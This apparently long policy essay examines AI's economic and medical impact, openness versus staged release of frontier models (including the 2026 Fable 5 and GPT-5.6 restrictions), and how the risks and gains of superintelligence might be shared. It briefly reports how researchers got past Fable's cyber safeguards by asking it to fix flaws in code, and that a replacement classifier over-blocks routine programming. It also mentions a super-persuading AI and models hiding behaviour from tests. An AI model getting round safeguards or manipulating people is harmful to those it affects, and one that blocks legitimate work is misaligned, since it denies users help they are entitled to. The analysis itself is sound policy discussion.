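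But these figures measure the amount of code written, and much of that code may help nobody. In June 2026 the World Bank was still asking why AI had not raised global productivity. One explanation is the "J-curve", the idea that measured productivity stagnates or dips at first because firms spend time and money on reorganising before they see results. The same thing happened with electricity. If this explanation is correct, the gains are only delayed, but the data so far can't show whether they are delayed or small.

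Medicine has moved much more slowly. Senior scientists at seven large drug companies say AI has cut the time needed to produce new molecules and move them into trials by as much as half, according to Ya Libnan's *AI is shrinking drug discovery timelines Big Pharma says* (2026). But AIAIAI.FYI reports that, as of October 2026, the FDA had not fully approved any drug that AI discovered or designed. Primack and Rychlewski (2026) headlined their article *AI is not yet driving drug development*.

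The nearest candidate is zasocitinib, a psoriasis pill from the Japanese company Takeda. The FDA should decide on it in mid-March 2027. Pharmaphorum reports that in a direct comparison, zasocitinib completely cleared the skin of 35% of patients after 16 weeks, compared with 14% for Sotyktu. Whether it counts as an AI drug is debatable, because Nimbus, the company that discovered it, combined machine learning with physics-based simulations, and there is no agreed standard for the label.

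Rentosertib has a better claim to it. Insilico Medicine used AI both to choose the drug's target in the body and to design the molecule, which treats idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a fatal scarring of the lungs. In a phase 2 trial with 71 patients, the 18 on the highest dose gained an average of 98 millilitres of lung capacity over 12 weeks, while the 17 on a placebo lost an average of 20 millilitres. The result is encouraging, but the groups were small and the trial was short.

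Finding the drug also took much less time than the steps that followed. Insilico went from a target to a candidate molecule in about 18 months and had the molecule by early 2021. The first patient in phase 3 received a dose more than five years later, in September 2026 (Insilico Medicine, 2026). An anonymous online tally, *Number of Diseases Cured by AI* (2026), lists 320 patients in this trial, each treated for 52 weeks. If recruitment takes a year, the last patients will finish in late 2028, so approval before 2029 is very unlikely.

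Other candidates have failed. Bilodeau mentions a treatment for the nerve disease ALS, based on a target that Verge Genomics identified with AI, which didn't get beyond an early trial. She also reports that AI drugs have done better than others in phase 1, but that this advantage might not last. In an early count by Madura Jayatunga and colleagues (2024), 80–90% of AI-discovered molecules passed phase 1, but of the very few that had reached phase 2, only about 40% passed, close to the usual rate. If this pattern holds, AI is good at finding safe molecules but not yet much better than other methods at finding effective ones.

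Several years of rapid progress in AI have so far made little difference to patients through new medicines. The lack of approvals does not show that AI designs poor drugs, because even a good molecule designed by a 2026 model could not have completed its trials by now. In *Top 12 AI Drug Discovery Signals Of 2026*, Dogum (2026), the editor of a trade publication, describes a surge of investment but is "highly doubtful" that AI will cure most diseases within ten years.

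The two-for-one rule gives a rough value for the time savings that drug companies report. If early-stage work on a drug normally takes five years and AI halves it, patients get the drug two and a half years sooner. If the drug would otherwise take 30 years to reach everyone, a health ministry or a donor could save as many lives by cutting that to 25.

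## How widely the most capable systems should be released

Component (b) of expeditious progress is wide access to products and applications, which doesn't settle who should have the systems themselves. For example, a health ministry can bring an AI-designed drug to more patients without giving anyone the system that designed it. A developer can share a system to different degrees, and the more it shares, the more other people can do with the system and the less control the developer has.

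| What the developer releases | What other people can do | What control the developer keeps |
|---|---|---|
| Results, such as a drug or a software repair | Use the result | Nearly all |
| Use of the model as an online service | Set it their own tasks | It can block requests, look for misuse and withdraw the model |
| The model's weights, which are the numbers it learned in training | Run, copy and alter the model on their own computers | Almost none |
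| Source code and research methods | Build rival models | None, apart from any lead in computing power and data |

Access to a model's results alone isn't enough for many purposes. A student who wants a tutor or a small firm that wants its accounts checked needs to use a general-purpose model directly, because developers can't foresee every such task and sell a finished answer to each. But the same model might help someone attack a bank or a power station.

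### Openness and the pace of invention

Bostrom (2016), in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, examined the last and most generous kind of release. He uses "openness" mainly to mean putting all relevant source code into the public domain as soon as practicable and publishing freely about algorithms and ideas.

Software costs little to copy, so publishing an algorithm makes existing technology cheap to use. But a company that has to give its ideas away can't charge a monopoly price for them, so it may spend less on finding new ones.

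Companies would still have some reasons to invent. Copying an idea takes time, so the inventor keeps a head start, and a firm can give software away and sell support for it. Talented young researchers prefer employers who let them publish, because publications build their reputations. Companies would also waste less effort on patents and on repeating one another's work.

Bostrom concludes that one laboratory voluntarily becoming more open would probably speed up progress, but that the effect of a law or norm pushing every laboratory towards openness is unclear. If such a law or norm slowed invention slightly, cheaper access might make up for it. By the two-for-one rule, a year's delay in inventing a single product is worth accepting if the product then takes over two years less to spread. But a lower rate of invention delays each successive product by more than the last, so the loss would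 keep growing.

If openness speeds progress, people alive today gain most, and superintelligence might arrive in time to prevent a catastrophe from another source. But an earlier arrival would leave less time to prepare. Safety research could also fall behind, because safety researchers would probably publish most of their work anyway and so would benefit less from a general move towards openness. Bostrom gives these effects fairly little weight because a small increase in openness would change the pace only modestly.

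### A closer race

The effect on competition worries him more. If all developers have the same algorithms, they differ only in computing power and data, so more of them will be near the front when someone is about to build superintelligence.

Suppose a team has a working system but needs six more months to build and test ways to control it. With a two-year lead, the team can take that time, but with a two-month lead, a competitor would overtake it while it waited. If there are many close competitors, at least one would probably go ahead without adequate safeguards. The advice to be "swift to harbor, slow to berth" therefore depends on the leader being far enough ahead to wait.

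A close race also makes it harder to choose a safer system that performs less well. If safety measures made an AI run a hundred times slower, a developer with close rivals could hardly adopt them without falling behind. A developer that was far ahead might use the slow system until researchers found a better method.

Bostrom gives little weight to the argument that openness makes AI safer by keeping the race close, so that many AIs of similar strength could restrain any one that went wrong. AIs built from the same published code may all have the same flaw, and a balance of power among them needn't protect people, just as competition among modern humans did little to protect other human species.

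A better reply is that openness might make developers less eager to win. If they expect to share in the benefits even when a rival builds superintelligence first, they have less reason to cut corners on safety. Sharing research now could create that expectation, and it would probably do little harm to safety if superintelligence is far off, since the ideas would have spread by then anyway. A laboratory could stop publishing as superintelligence got closer. But Bostrom notes that a laboratory that is free to stop publishing hasn't made a credible promise to share.

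### Whether openness prevents a small group from taking control

Elon Musk, an OpenAI co-founder, said in 2015 that the best defence against misuse was to "empower as many people as possible to have AI". If many developers have comparable systems, none of them can easily keep the benefits for itself or impose its wishes on everyone else. Bostrom thinks this may make a close race desirable on the person-affecting view. For any individual, getting some share of an enormously rich future may matter far more than its size.

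However, openness could also help a small group win. Bostrom illustrates this with a simple model in which building an AI requires k key ideas. In a given period, a lone researcher finds each idea with probability p, and a larger group finds each with a higher probability q. The group is (q/p)^k times as likely as the lone researcher to find them all.

If p is 10%, a group of ten has a q of about 65%. The group is 6.5 times as likely as one person to succeed when the AI requires only one idea, and nearly 12,000 times as likely when it requires five. If research is secret, each group has to find all five ideas, which strongly favours large organisations. If everyone publishes and only the last idea is missing, a small team has a fair chance of finding it first. That team could take control if it had enough computing power to exploit the discovery before others caught up. If computing power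 is what is scarce, rather than ideas, openness favours governments and others who are already rich and powerful.

Having many independent developers also makes it harder to solve problems that require everyone to cooperate. Suppose it becomes cheap to engineer a destructive microbe but remains very expensive to protect against one. If many independent groups had the technology, one of them would probably release the microbe eventually, by accident or on purpose. Preventing this may require a world order in which one body can make binding decisions for everyone, which Bostrom calls a singleton. He expects openness to make any singleton less likely, whether democratic or despotic. That would reduce the risk of global despotism but make disasters like the microbe's release harder to prevent.

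Openness also lets outsiders examine AI systems. Their work could make the systems more powerful as well as safer, but Bostrom suggests that safety might gain more. Developers can easily deceive themselves about whether a system is safe, whereas they soon find out if it can't do its job. Outsiders may also care more about the public good than people with a financial stake in the system.

His recommendations therefore depend on what developers disclose. Sharing safety techniques seems clearly good to him, as long as it doesn't reveal too much else, and openness about goals and governance is generally welcome. Openness about capabilities helps society prepare but might intensify the race. Openness about code and science could make the race closer, which he judges would on balance increase existential risk. He calls the whole analysis tentative.

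### Early and wide access to superintelligent help

These arguments mostly concern who can build advanced AI, but MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, are more concerned with who can use its advice. They expect that once AI can do the work of human researchers, it will produce a century's worth of technological progress in less than ten years. Governments would then have to decide about new weapons, automated armies and the rights of digital minds much faster than their institutions normally can.

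MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that not all of these decisions can wait until aligned superintelligence can help with them, because some of the problems will arise before then. For example, a group could use AI of intermediate ability to seize control of a country, and would then control any superintelligence the country built later.

They therefore want useful help to arrive earlier, which doesn't require building superintelligence earlier. Developers can collect the data an AI adviser needs on a particular subject, and governments can change the purchasing and privacy rules that keep officials from using it. When they wrote, American and British civil servants working on sensitive matters couldn't easily use the most powerful models available to the public. If progress is ten times as fast as usual, two and a half years' worth of change happens in three months, so after a short delay, advice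 could arrive too late for the decision it was meant to inform.

Supporters of wide access argue that if only company leaders and a few officials have superintelligent advisers, others will struggle to hold those leaders and officials to account. A court or an opposition party would have to find the flaws in plans written with the help of an adviser far more capable than any of its own.

Even a brief period of exclusive access could have lasting effects if growth keeps accelerating. MacAskill and Moorhouse give a toy example in which the size of an economy at time t is e^(t²), and one country is always one unit of time ahead of another. The leader's economy is 20 times as large as the follower's at t = 1 and about 150 times as large at t = 2. No economy grows like this today, so the example is a warning about an intelligence explosion, not about waiting a few weeks for access to a chatbot.

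Wide access also gives better advisers to people who want to seize power or spread lies. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest that developers could train models to refuse to help with power grabs, and should withhold particular dangerous knowledge, such as how to design a biological weapon. They want access to be as wide as possible "without increasing other catastrophic risks". The condition is sensible, but somebody has to decide when a release meets it.

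### Release and restriction in 2026

In June 2026 Anthropic and the US government disagreed about how widely the most capable systems should be released. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the company released two versions of the same underlying model on 9 June. Claude Fable 5 went to the general public with strong safeguards, including classifiers, smaller AI systems that block requests that look like attempts to break into computers. Claude Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small group of trusted partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

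On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to bar all foreign nationals, including those living in the United States, from both versions. Anthropic had no quick and reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it withdrew both versions from everyone. President Trump had signed a separate executive order on 2 June. According to Fortune (2026), that order called for a framework under which companies could voluntarily give the government access to powerful models for up to 30 days before a broader release.

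The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around Fable's safeguards. They had got the model to identify several software flaws and to write code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic tested weaker models and found that several, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, could identify the same flaws, and that every model it tried could write the same code. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic objected that the government's letter gave no details of the danger, and argued that applying the same standard to everyone would essentially halt new releases by all the leading developers.

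Anthropic had an obvious interest in reaching these conclusions. But the government made its case to the company verbally, and the Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian research group, could not point to any report of an expert-led evaluation behind that case. The public evidence suggests that attackers could have used another model to do most of what the withdrawal prevented.

The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable returned the next day. In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocks the Amazon technique in over 99% of cases. It also blocks harmless requests from people doing routine programming more often.

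OpenAI had a milder experience with its GPT-5.6 models. On 26 June it gave them to only about 20 companies, the number reported in Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI's *Previewing GPT‑5.6 Sol* (2026) says the company limited the release at the government's request, and that such a process shouldn't become the long-term default because it "keeps the best tools from users, developers, enterprises, cyber defenders, and global partners". The administration approved a broad launch on 8 July.

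The executive order explicitly creates no licensing requirement. But Adam Conner argues in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress) that no company can treat the government's requests as voluntary after seeing what happened to Anthropic. The administration reportedly completed its framework in August but did not publish it. In October, Conner wrote in *The Many Open Questions* (2026) that it was still unclear which models the framework covered and whether companies could share models with other governments.

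Laboratories also keep some models entirely to themselves. On 5 December Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced that, while testing unreleased models, each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government first and are withholding their methods. They advise everyone to move quickly to newer "post-quantum" standards, which don't have these weaknesses, and plan to finish moving their own systems in the first half of 2027 instead of several years from now.

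Many American companies use Chinese models whose weights anyone can download. *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (Smalley, 2026) reports that a congressional investigation focused on Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere, which makes the programming tool Cursor. The companies used the models for customer service, programming and taking inventory. The investigation's report, by the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and a second committee, attributes the trend to the models' low cost, easy customisation and performance close to that of the best models.

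### What waits under staged release, and what it gains

In a staged release, a developer gives a model to a few users first and to more people later. The delays in June and July were short. The public went without Fable for 19 days and waited 12 days for the government to approve the broad launch of GPT-5.6, and people could use slightly older models in the meantime. Most people in the world don't use AI, so they lost little directly. A delay of a few weeks also hardly matters for a medicine that will take decades to reach everyone.

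The wait does more harm to people whose work depends on having the best model, such as programmers, scientists and, above all, those who defend computer systems. People outside America may wait longest. Some American organisations regained access to Mythos on 26 June, but four days later Anthropic was still negotiating access for other partners at home and abroad.

Releasing a model to a small number of trusted users first lets developers test their safeguards before millions of people have it, and lets defenders fix flaws before attackers find them. Suppose defenders with early access fix half of the remaining flaws each month. After a two-month head start, a quarter of the flaws are left when the public gets the model. But if another developer publishes an equally capable model after one month, attackers can already look for the half that remain. Holding back the first model for the second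 month then achieves little, and it keeps a useful tool from defenders who don't have early access.

The value of staged release depends on how far the restricted model is ahead of models anyone can download. That lead may be hard to preserve even if American laboratories publish no weights. The House Homeland Security Committee says that much of China's apparent progress rests on abilities extracted from American models. If that is right, selling access to a model as an online service also helps rivals catch up, though less directly than publishing its weights would.

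Staged release is more attractive when those with early access can pass on what they learn. If a trusted partner finds a flaw in a web browser, the browser's maker can repair it and send the update to everyone, including people who never had access to Mythos. The cryptography announcement follows the same principle. Any bank can adopt the new standards without knowing how to break the old ones, while publishing the methods now would help attackers before most organisations had switched. But secrecy prevents outside experts from checking the findings or working out which systems are in most danger. It also can't last indefinitely, since Anthropic and OpenAI warn that American laboratories aren't the only ones doing this research.

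Nobody can take open weights away from users who have downloaded them, an advantage no online service can offer. A company that had built a product on Fable lost the model overnight on 12 June, whereas one that had downloaded a Chinese model could have continued as before. Poorer countries have the same reason to want models they can run themselves. But if someone discovers that a published model is dangerous, its makers can't withdraw it either. Khawam (2026) writes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that developers "lose control" once they publish the weights.

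The congressional investigators fear that Chinese models may behave in ways that ordinary tests don't detect, and that removing them later would take years and cost billions of dollars, as removing network equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei did. The comparison is imperfect, because software can be replaced without removing physical equipment, but a company that has built its products around one model would still have to redo a good deal of work.

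Restrictions on American models could make this dependence worse. RANE (2026), a risk-analysis firm, warned that the restrictions might slow American innovation and help Chinese developers sell competing models abroad. Customers who switched to downloadable models would be using AI that no developer could monitor.

### Concentrated power and dangerous abilities

Whoever decides which users are trusted gains power over everyone else. In his article for the Center for American Progress, Conner imagines an administration that secretly gives the latest models to its own party before an election but not to the other party, or that delays a company's model while approving one from a competitor in which the president has invested. He has no evidence that either has happened, but nobody outside the government could easily rule them out while the rules remain secret.

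Critics of wide release reply that it spreads dangerous abilities along with useful ones. Suppose a model could help any user cause a catastrophe, and each user has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so each year. With 20 users, the yearly chance of a catastrophe is 0.002%. With a million users, it is 63%. Wide access to such an ability would be disastrous even if nearly everyone were trustworthy.

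This calculation assumes that one misuse is enough and that nobody can stop it. That may be nearly true of an engineered disease, but it is less true of hacking, because defenders can use the same model to find and repair flaws. The calculation also assumes that people in a small group are no more likely to abuse an ability than anyone else. But someone with exclusive control of a powerful system has more to gain from abusing it, and others are less able to resist.

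The two concerns partly apply to different abilities. To hold a government or company to account, people mainly need good analysis, forecasts and legal advice, and few need help designing a pathogen. A developer can therefore offer a model's general abilities widely and restrict a few dangerous ones, as Anthropic did with Fable and Mythos. The case for wide access is strong where misuse would do limited damage, where defenders gain at least as much as attackers, or where an equally capable model is already public. It is weak where a single misuse could kill millions and protection would take years to build.

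Restricting a few abilities still leaves a small group with exclusive use of them, so it matters how governments and companies choose that group. Conner wants Congress to require disclosure and allow companies to challenge restrictions in court. Anthropic also accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe releases, if it uses a transparent legal process based on technical facts. Such a process could reduce the risk of favouritism without giving everyone the restricted abilities.

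Some abilities would still be hard to classify. According to Anthropic, the technique that led to Fable's withdrawal was essentially to ask the model to read some code and fix any flaws in it. A programmer protecting a hospital's computers would ask for the same thing.

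## What is owed to people who bear the risk

People who never use a frontier model and have no say in its release can still die if it causes a catastrophe. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of a little girl in a village in Azerbaijan who has never heard of AI but would bear the risk along with everyone else if someone built superintelligence. They conclude that she should also get a share of the gains, which is the basis of their universal benefit criterion.

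### From shared risk to shared gains

The argument has four premises:

1. Building superintelligence carries some risk of killing everyone.
2. The risk falls on everybody alive at the time, including people who take no part in the project and never agreed to it.
3. Whoever exposes other people to a risk owes them something for it.
4. If the worst happens, nobody will be left to pay or to receive payment, so the debt has to be for the risk itself and not for the harm.

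It follows that if the transition goes well, everyone should get some of the benefits. The last two premises amount to what Bostrom and colleagues call the Risk Compensation Principle, which they suggest for public policy in general. Courts usually wait for the harm and then make the person responsible pay. That fails when the victims are dead or that person can't afford the damages, and human extinction is the extreme case of both.

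The third premise needs care because risky activities often help strangers as well as endangering them. Suppose a vaccine laboratory puts its neighbours at slight risk of a leak and saves thousands of people who never pay it anything. If it has to pay for the risk but gets no credit for the lives saved, it may close even though it does far more good than harm. Bostrom and colleagues acknowledge this problem in a footnote. An AI developer could similarly argue that cures for disease will compensate the girl many times over for the risk, but this is a good answer only if the cures reach her.

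The argument is also vague about how much she should get. Bostrom and colleagues first say that fairness requires a "commensurate" portion of the benefits, but the criterion itself requires only "some share", which a single dollar would satisfy. Jones's figures on the value of life give a rough idea of the difference. If a year of life is worth six times a year's consumption, someone with 40 years left should want about 2.4 years' consumption in return for a 1% risk of immediate death. For an American that is about $100,000. Paying the same to eight billion people would cost $800 trillion, ten times the world's output in 2017.

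The same method would give the girl far less than an American, because her family consumes less, although she has at least as many years to lose. An equal payment to everyone avoids that unfairness, but it might not be enough if the risk were 20% instead of 1%, since many people would refuse such a gamble at any price.

### Insurance against losing the race

Bostrom and colleagues add two arguments for sharing that don't depend on anyone being owed compensation. One is that an agreement to share works as insurance. Nobody knows for certain who will build superintelligence, and most people gain less from an extra dollar the richer they are, so they should want to agree in advance that the winner will share.

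Suppose ten countries have equal incomes and equal chances of winning. The winner's income rises to 100 times its present level, and the others' incomes stay the same. If every doubling of income adds the same amount to well-being, this gamble is worth only as much to each country as a guaranteed income of 1.6 times today's. If the winner promises in advance to divide a tenth of its gain among the other nine, the losers end up with 2.1 times their present income, and the gamble is worth as much as a guaranteed income of about three times today's.

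A country that is ahead has less reason to share, but it still has some. With a 60% chance of winning, it should refuse to divide everything equally but agree to give away a tenth. It would do better with no agreement at all only if its chance rose above about 88%. Such an agreement will therefore be easier to make while the outcome is in doubt. Someone also has to enforce it, which may be difficult if superintelligence makes the winner more powerful than everyone else combined.

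This argument gives the girl little support. Azerbaijan has almost no chance of winning, so the leading countries would gain nothing for themselves by insuring it. Her claim has to rest on fairness or on other people's generosity.

Bostrom and colleagues apply the same reasoning to power. Most people would rather be sure of running their own lives than have a 10% chance of running ten people's lives and a 90% chance of running none. On this view, people need rights and some control over their circumstances, which money alone doesn't provide.

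### What a small share of great wealth could buy

The other argument is that sharing becomes cheap if the world gets rich enough. Bostrom and colleagues imagine guaranteeing everyone $40,000 a year at a cost of 5% of world output. With the 7.6 billion people alive when they wrote, the sum is

$40,000 × 7.6 billion = $304 trillion a year

$304 trillion ÷ 0.05 ≈ $6 quadrillion

World output in 2017 was $81 trillion at market exchange rates, or $128 trillion after adjusting for lower prices in poorer countries. The economy would therefore have to grow to about 50 to 75 times its 2017 size, or double roughly six times. At 3% growth a year, that would take 130 to 150 years. If the economy doubled every year, as the economist Robin Hanson thinks possible once machines match human intelligence, it would take about six years.

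In 2017, 5% of world output would have given each person about $530, a small supplement. The same percentage becomes a comfortable living as the economy grows. Bostrom and colleagues point out that the ten richest Americans already give away about 10% on average, twice the rate their example needs.

In a very rich world, how much the rich give matters less than whether they give anything at all. If one state could provide an excellent life for everyone on Earth with 0.1% of its output, raising its giving from nothing to 0.1% would do far more good than raising it from 0.1% to 10%. This is the reasoning behind epsilon-magnanimity, and it applies to other goals, such as animal welfare. A government that cares even slightly about farm animals will protect them once doing so costs almost nothing.

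Foreign aid offers some evidence of how people behave when a small share of their income would help others a great deal. GovAI counts nearly 700 million people in extreme poverty. One per cent of world output in 2017 would have given each of them over $1,100 a year, more than they live on. In 2023, only five of 31 rich countries exceeded the United Nations target of giving 0.7% of national income in foreign aid. People may be more willing to give when it costs them 0.1%, but the record suggests that someone should secure the commitment beforehand.

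### Products, income, ownership or a vote

Selling useful products doesn't benefit everyone if some people can't afford them. GovAI estimated in early 2025 that moderate use of a leading model cost a software developer about $18 a month. That was about 9% of monthly output per head in India and 17% in Ethiopia. Prices have been falling fast and some models are free to download, but that doesn't help people without internet access.

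A buyer also gains from a product only the difference between what it is worth to her and what she pays. That difference may be small for a chatbot subscription, but it is enormous for a cheap drug that saves her life, and might compensate her for the risk better than any cash payment. Products can therefore provide the compensation owed in practice, but only if somebody makes sure that the valuable ones reach the poor.

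Income is more flexible because people can spend it on AI or anything else, and it can support someone who has lost her job to a machine. But somebody has to decide who receives it. If the money goes through governments, corrupt officials may keep some of it, and if it goes directly to citizens, outsiders are deciding how to allocate resources in another country.

Owning shares in AI companies would give people an income that rises when those companies do well. Noema's *OpenAI Proposes A ‘Social Contract’ For The Intelligence Age* argues that as machines replace labour, wealth will go mostly to those who "own the robots", so more people should own them. GovAI adds that shares are a form of insurance, since they would presumably be worth most when AI disrupts the economy most. *Open Global Investment as a Governance Model for AGI* proposes spreading ownership through international investment.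 That would help people with savings to invest, but the girl's family may have none.

There is also a case for sharing the profits from an AI system even if it is perfectly safe. *Democratising AI* (2023) observes that generative AI draws its value from training data that people produced over centuries, and that sharing the profits would acknowledge their work.

None of these lets anyone refuse the risk. People need a vote or some other form of control to do that, and most schemes for sharing the gains don't provide one.

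### How binding the schemes are

The most detailed voluntary scheme comes from O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues (2019), in *The Windfall Clause*, which shares two authors with the paper on policy for superintelligence. AI companies would sign a contract, long before any of them expected to make a fortune, to give away part of any profits that were enormous by the standards of the world economy. The rates work like income tax bands:

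| Profits as a share of world output | Share given away within this band |
|---|---|
| Up to 0.1% | Nothing |
| 0.1% to 1% | 1% |
| 1% to 10% | 20% |
| Over 10% | 50% |

In the paper's example, a company makes a profit of $5 trillion in 2060, when world output is $268 trillion. It owes $24 billion on the second band and $464 billion on the third, or $488 billion in all. That is nearly a tenth of its profits, but if ten billion people shared it equally, each would get about $49 a year. The $40,000 income would cost 5% of world output, and for one company to owe that much, its profits would have to exceed 16% of world output.

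The amount pledged depends heavily on how concentrated profits are. One company with profits of 10% of world output would owe about 20 times as much as ten companies with 1% each. The Clause therefore protects people best when a single company far outearns the rest. It also gives a company a reason to split itself up, which is one form of evasion the contract would have to guard against.

Signing the pledge would cost a company little at first, because any given company is very unlikely to earn a windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues assume a 1% chance of the $5 trillion outcome and put the expected cost in 2019 at $649 million. Their stated assumptions give about $1 billion, which a large company could still tolerate. They argue that American company law would allow the pledge for the same reason it allows stock options, which look modest when a board grants them but may turn out to be worth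 billions.

Many people would prefer governments to tax the windfall. O'Keefe and colleagues accept that this might be better, and would have companies owe less under the Clause if taxes were high. But the Clause needs the agreement only of companies, not of a political majority, and its payments could reach people in countries that have no power to tax an American company.

It is difficult to get companies to sign a profit-sharing pledge and stay committed to it. OpenAI began with a cap on investors' returns, with anything above it going to a non-profit organisation. In 2025, GovAI wrote that OpenAI was reportedly planning to drop the cap to attract investors, and that no other company in the AI supply chain had a structure that obliged it to distribute profits above a threshold. Such a pledge costs a company nothing until its profits are large, which is also when people will need the money,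 so a pledge that the company can cancel is worth little.

In 2026 the discussion moved towards public funds. OpenAI's *Industrial policy for the Intelligence Age* (2026), released in April, proposed a fund that would give every citizen a stake in growth from AI. A bill from Senator Bernie Sanders goes much further. It would take half the stock of AI companies with annual sales above $200 million in a one-time tax, according to Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026). A board of seven, chosen by the president and confirmed by the Senate, would hold the shares and vote with them. Sanders wants the public to be able to stop developments that would harm it, and his bill is one of the few schemes that would give the public control as well as money.

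Sanders estimates that the fund would at first pay each person about $1,000 a year. The bill allows the fund to spend 5% of the value of its stock each year, so if it spent all of that on these payments, the AI businesses would together have to be worth about $13.6 trillion. The fund couldn't sell its shares, and Sanders acknowledges that many AI companies don't yet make the profits they would need to pay dividends. Roll Call judged in June that the bill was unlikely to pass while Republicans controlled Congress, but Tilo (2026) reports in *AI wealth fund proposal wins major support as corporate trust collapses* that most Americans in a July poll supported companies handing over half their stock.

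President Trump has also spoken of making the public a partner in AI companies. No legal mechanism for this existed, according to *Trump eyes public stake in $850bn OpenAI as Sanders wants 50%* (Stan, 2026). In July, OpenAI reportedly discussed giving the government 5% of the company (Abdullahi, 2026, *OpenAI Discusses Giving US Government 5% Stake, Report Says*).

| Scheme | Who would benefit | Rough value to each person | What would make it binding |
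|---|---|---|---|
| Windfall Clause, in the 2060 example | People worldwide | $49 a year, in 2010 dollars | A contract, once a company signs |
| Sanders's bill | Americans | $1,000 a year at first | An act of Congress |
| 5% of OpenAI at $850 billion | Americans | $125 of stock, once | An agreement with the government |

The two American schemes would pay nothing to the girl in Azerbaijan. The British member of parliament Liam Byrne proposed a National AI Dividend Fund for his own country in *A Piece of the Machine* (2026), and it presumably would not pay her either. National funds are easier to create because the people who would benefit can vote for them, but people in every country bear the risk.

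International proposals would cover more people, but none is binding yet. GovAI suggests that a group of governments could buy shares throughout the AI supply chain and distribute the dividends abroad. It leaves open whether each country or each person should get the same amount. T7's *Reducing global imbalances in AI* (2026), a paper for the G7 governments, recommends binding rights of access to shared computing infrastructure, along with clauses to keep the service running. If the G7 adopted them, these would protect a poor country from suddenly losing its AI supply. Adan and colleagues want to combine transfers of money and technology with measures to stop dangerous abilities from spreading, so that a scheme meant to compensate people for risk doesn't add to it.

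### Whether compensation can replace consent

Risking someone's life without asking them may be unacceptable even if they are paid generously. Häggström (2025), in *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*, imagines a taxi driver who reaches a bridge as it begins to lift and offers to jump the gap, which would save five minutes but carry a 1% chance of killing everyone in the car. Any sensible passenger would refuse, but the driver has at least asked. Häggström believed that OpenAI's upcoming release of GPT-5 might endanger the lives of eight billion people, and Sam Altman, who runs the company, had asked few or none of them.

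People also disagree about how much risk is acceptable. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson uses the term "Faust parameter" for the highest chance of extinction a person would accept in return for continued AI development, and sets his own at 2%. Häggström warns against applying such a figure to each new model separately, because if every release carried a 2% risk, extinction would be more likely than not after 35 releases. He puts the present risk well into double-digit percentages and thinks developers should have to prove that it is small.

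It is hard to say whose consent building superintelligence would require. In medicine each patient can refuse, but if each of eight billion people could veto superintelligence, nobody could build it, and the same rule would have stopped most large engineering projects. The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects that it is misleading to speak of informed consent if individuals have no veto. Häggström concludes that the medical model of consent doesn't fit and asks instead for democratic consent, through elections in which AI risk is a central issue and voters understand it. In *Full speed ahead*, his 2026 reply to Bostrom's paper on timing, he asks for consent from "a solid majority of the world's population" and criticises Bostrom for not mentioning consent.

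A majority vote would still leave many people exposed to the risk against their will. If two-thirds of the world agreed, more than two and a half billion people would not have, and children like the girl in Azerbaijan couldn't vote. They would all still be owed compensation. No existing institution could hold such a vote, and many of the governments that might speak for their citizens were never fairly elected.

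Consent could also become less meaningful as AI improves. Bostrom and colleagues describe a "super-persuader", a system that could talk almost anyone into almost anything. They suggest that agreement might then count only if the person had a capable AI adviser of their own. This is a reason to ask for people's consent before these systems can influence their answers.

Bostrom's paper on timing supplies one reply to Häggström, though it doesn't discuss consent. People also die while nobody builds superintelligence, and they didn't agree to that either. If a majority bans superintelligence, a dying patient who would gladly have taken the risk is still bound by their decision. So it is too simple to require consent for building superintelligence but not for banning it.

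Häggström could answer that nobody inflicts old age on the patient, whereas a developer would inflict a new danger on everyone else. The patient's wish for a cure doesn't entitle her to risk her neighbours' lives for it. This objection seems right against a company that acts alone. It has less force if most people want to go ahead, because then the minority is asking to decide for the majority.

Decker offers a different reply in *If No One Builds It, Everyone Dies*. We all endanger other people without asking them, for instance by driving to work or passing on the flu, so imposing a risk can't be wrong in itself. That is true, but the chance that a given drive kills someone is tiny, and most people who bear the risks of traffic also benefit from it. Legislatures also set speed limits, and many countries require drivers to carry insurance for people they injure. The comparison supports public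 rules and compensation at least as well as it supports going ahead without permission.

Finally, Bostrom can say that working out a trade-off doesn't settle who should decide. He made a similar point to Kulveit about doctors and patients. Häggström anticipates this defence and finds it infuriating. He thinks Bostrom is responsible for choosing to publish this analysis first and leave future generations for later, and he fears that policymakers will take its results literally. But voters can't give informed consent without some account of what they would gain and lose, so the analysis is useful to Häggström's cause. His complaint is fairer against the paper's advice, which is addressed to whoever controls the timing, regardless of how they came to control it.

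Häggström also doubts the models' assumptions about what people want. He predicts that the average person, if asked, would not accept even a 1% risk of dying in an AI catastrophe in 2030 for a chance to live to 1,000.

### The pace people say they want

None of the surveys below asked that question, but several asked Americans how fast AI should develop. Pew Research Center's *Roughly two-thirds of Americans say AI is advancing too quickly* (2026) has the most neutral wording. The other two polls in the table come from Balara's *Voters say go slow on AI development* (2025), which reports on a Fox News survey, and Axios' *Americans to business* (2025).

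| Survey | Respondents | Choices | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew, February 2026 | 5,119 US adults | AI is advancing too quickly / at about the right pace / too slowly / not sure | 63% / 19% / 2% / 16% |
| Fox News, December 2025 | US registered voters | Develop AI carefully to manage risks / rapidly to stay ahead of countries like China | 8 in 10 / 2 in 10 |
| Axios Harris, 2025 | Americans | Go slowly and get it right first time, even if breakthroughs come later / go quickly, even with mistakes | 77% / 23% |

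Pew's sample is good because it came from a panel of randomly selected adults, and 87% of those contacted for this survey replied (Pew Research Center, *Methodology*, 2026). Excluding people who were unsure, three-quarters said AI was advancing too quickly. This is close to the results of the two polls that offered only two choices, so the preference for a slower pace doesn't depend on one wording of the question.

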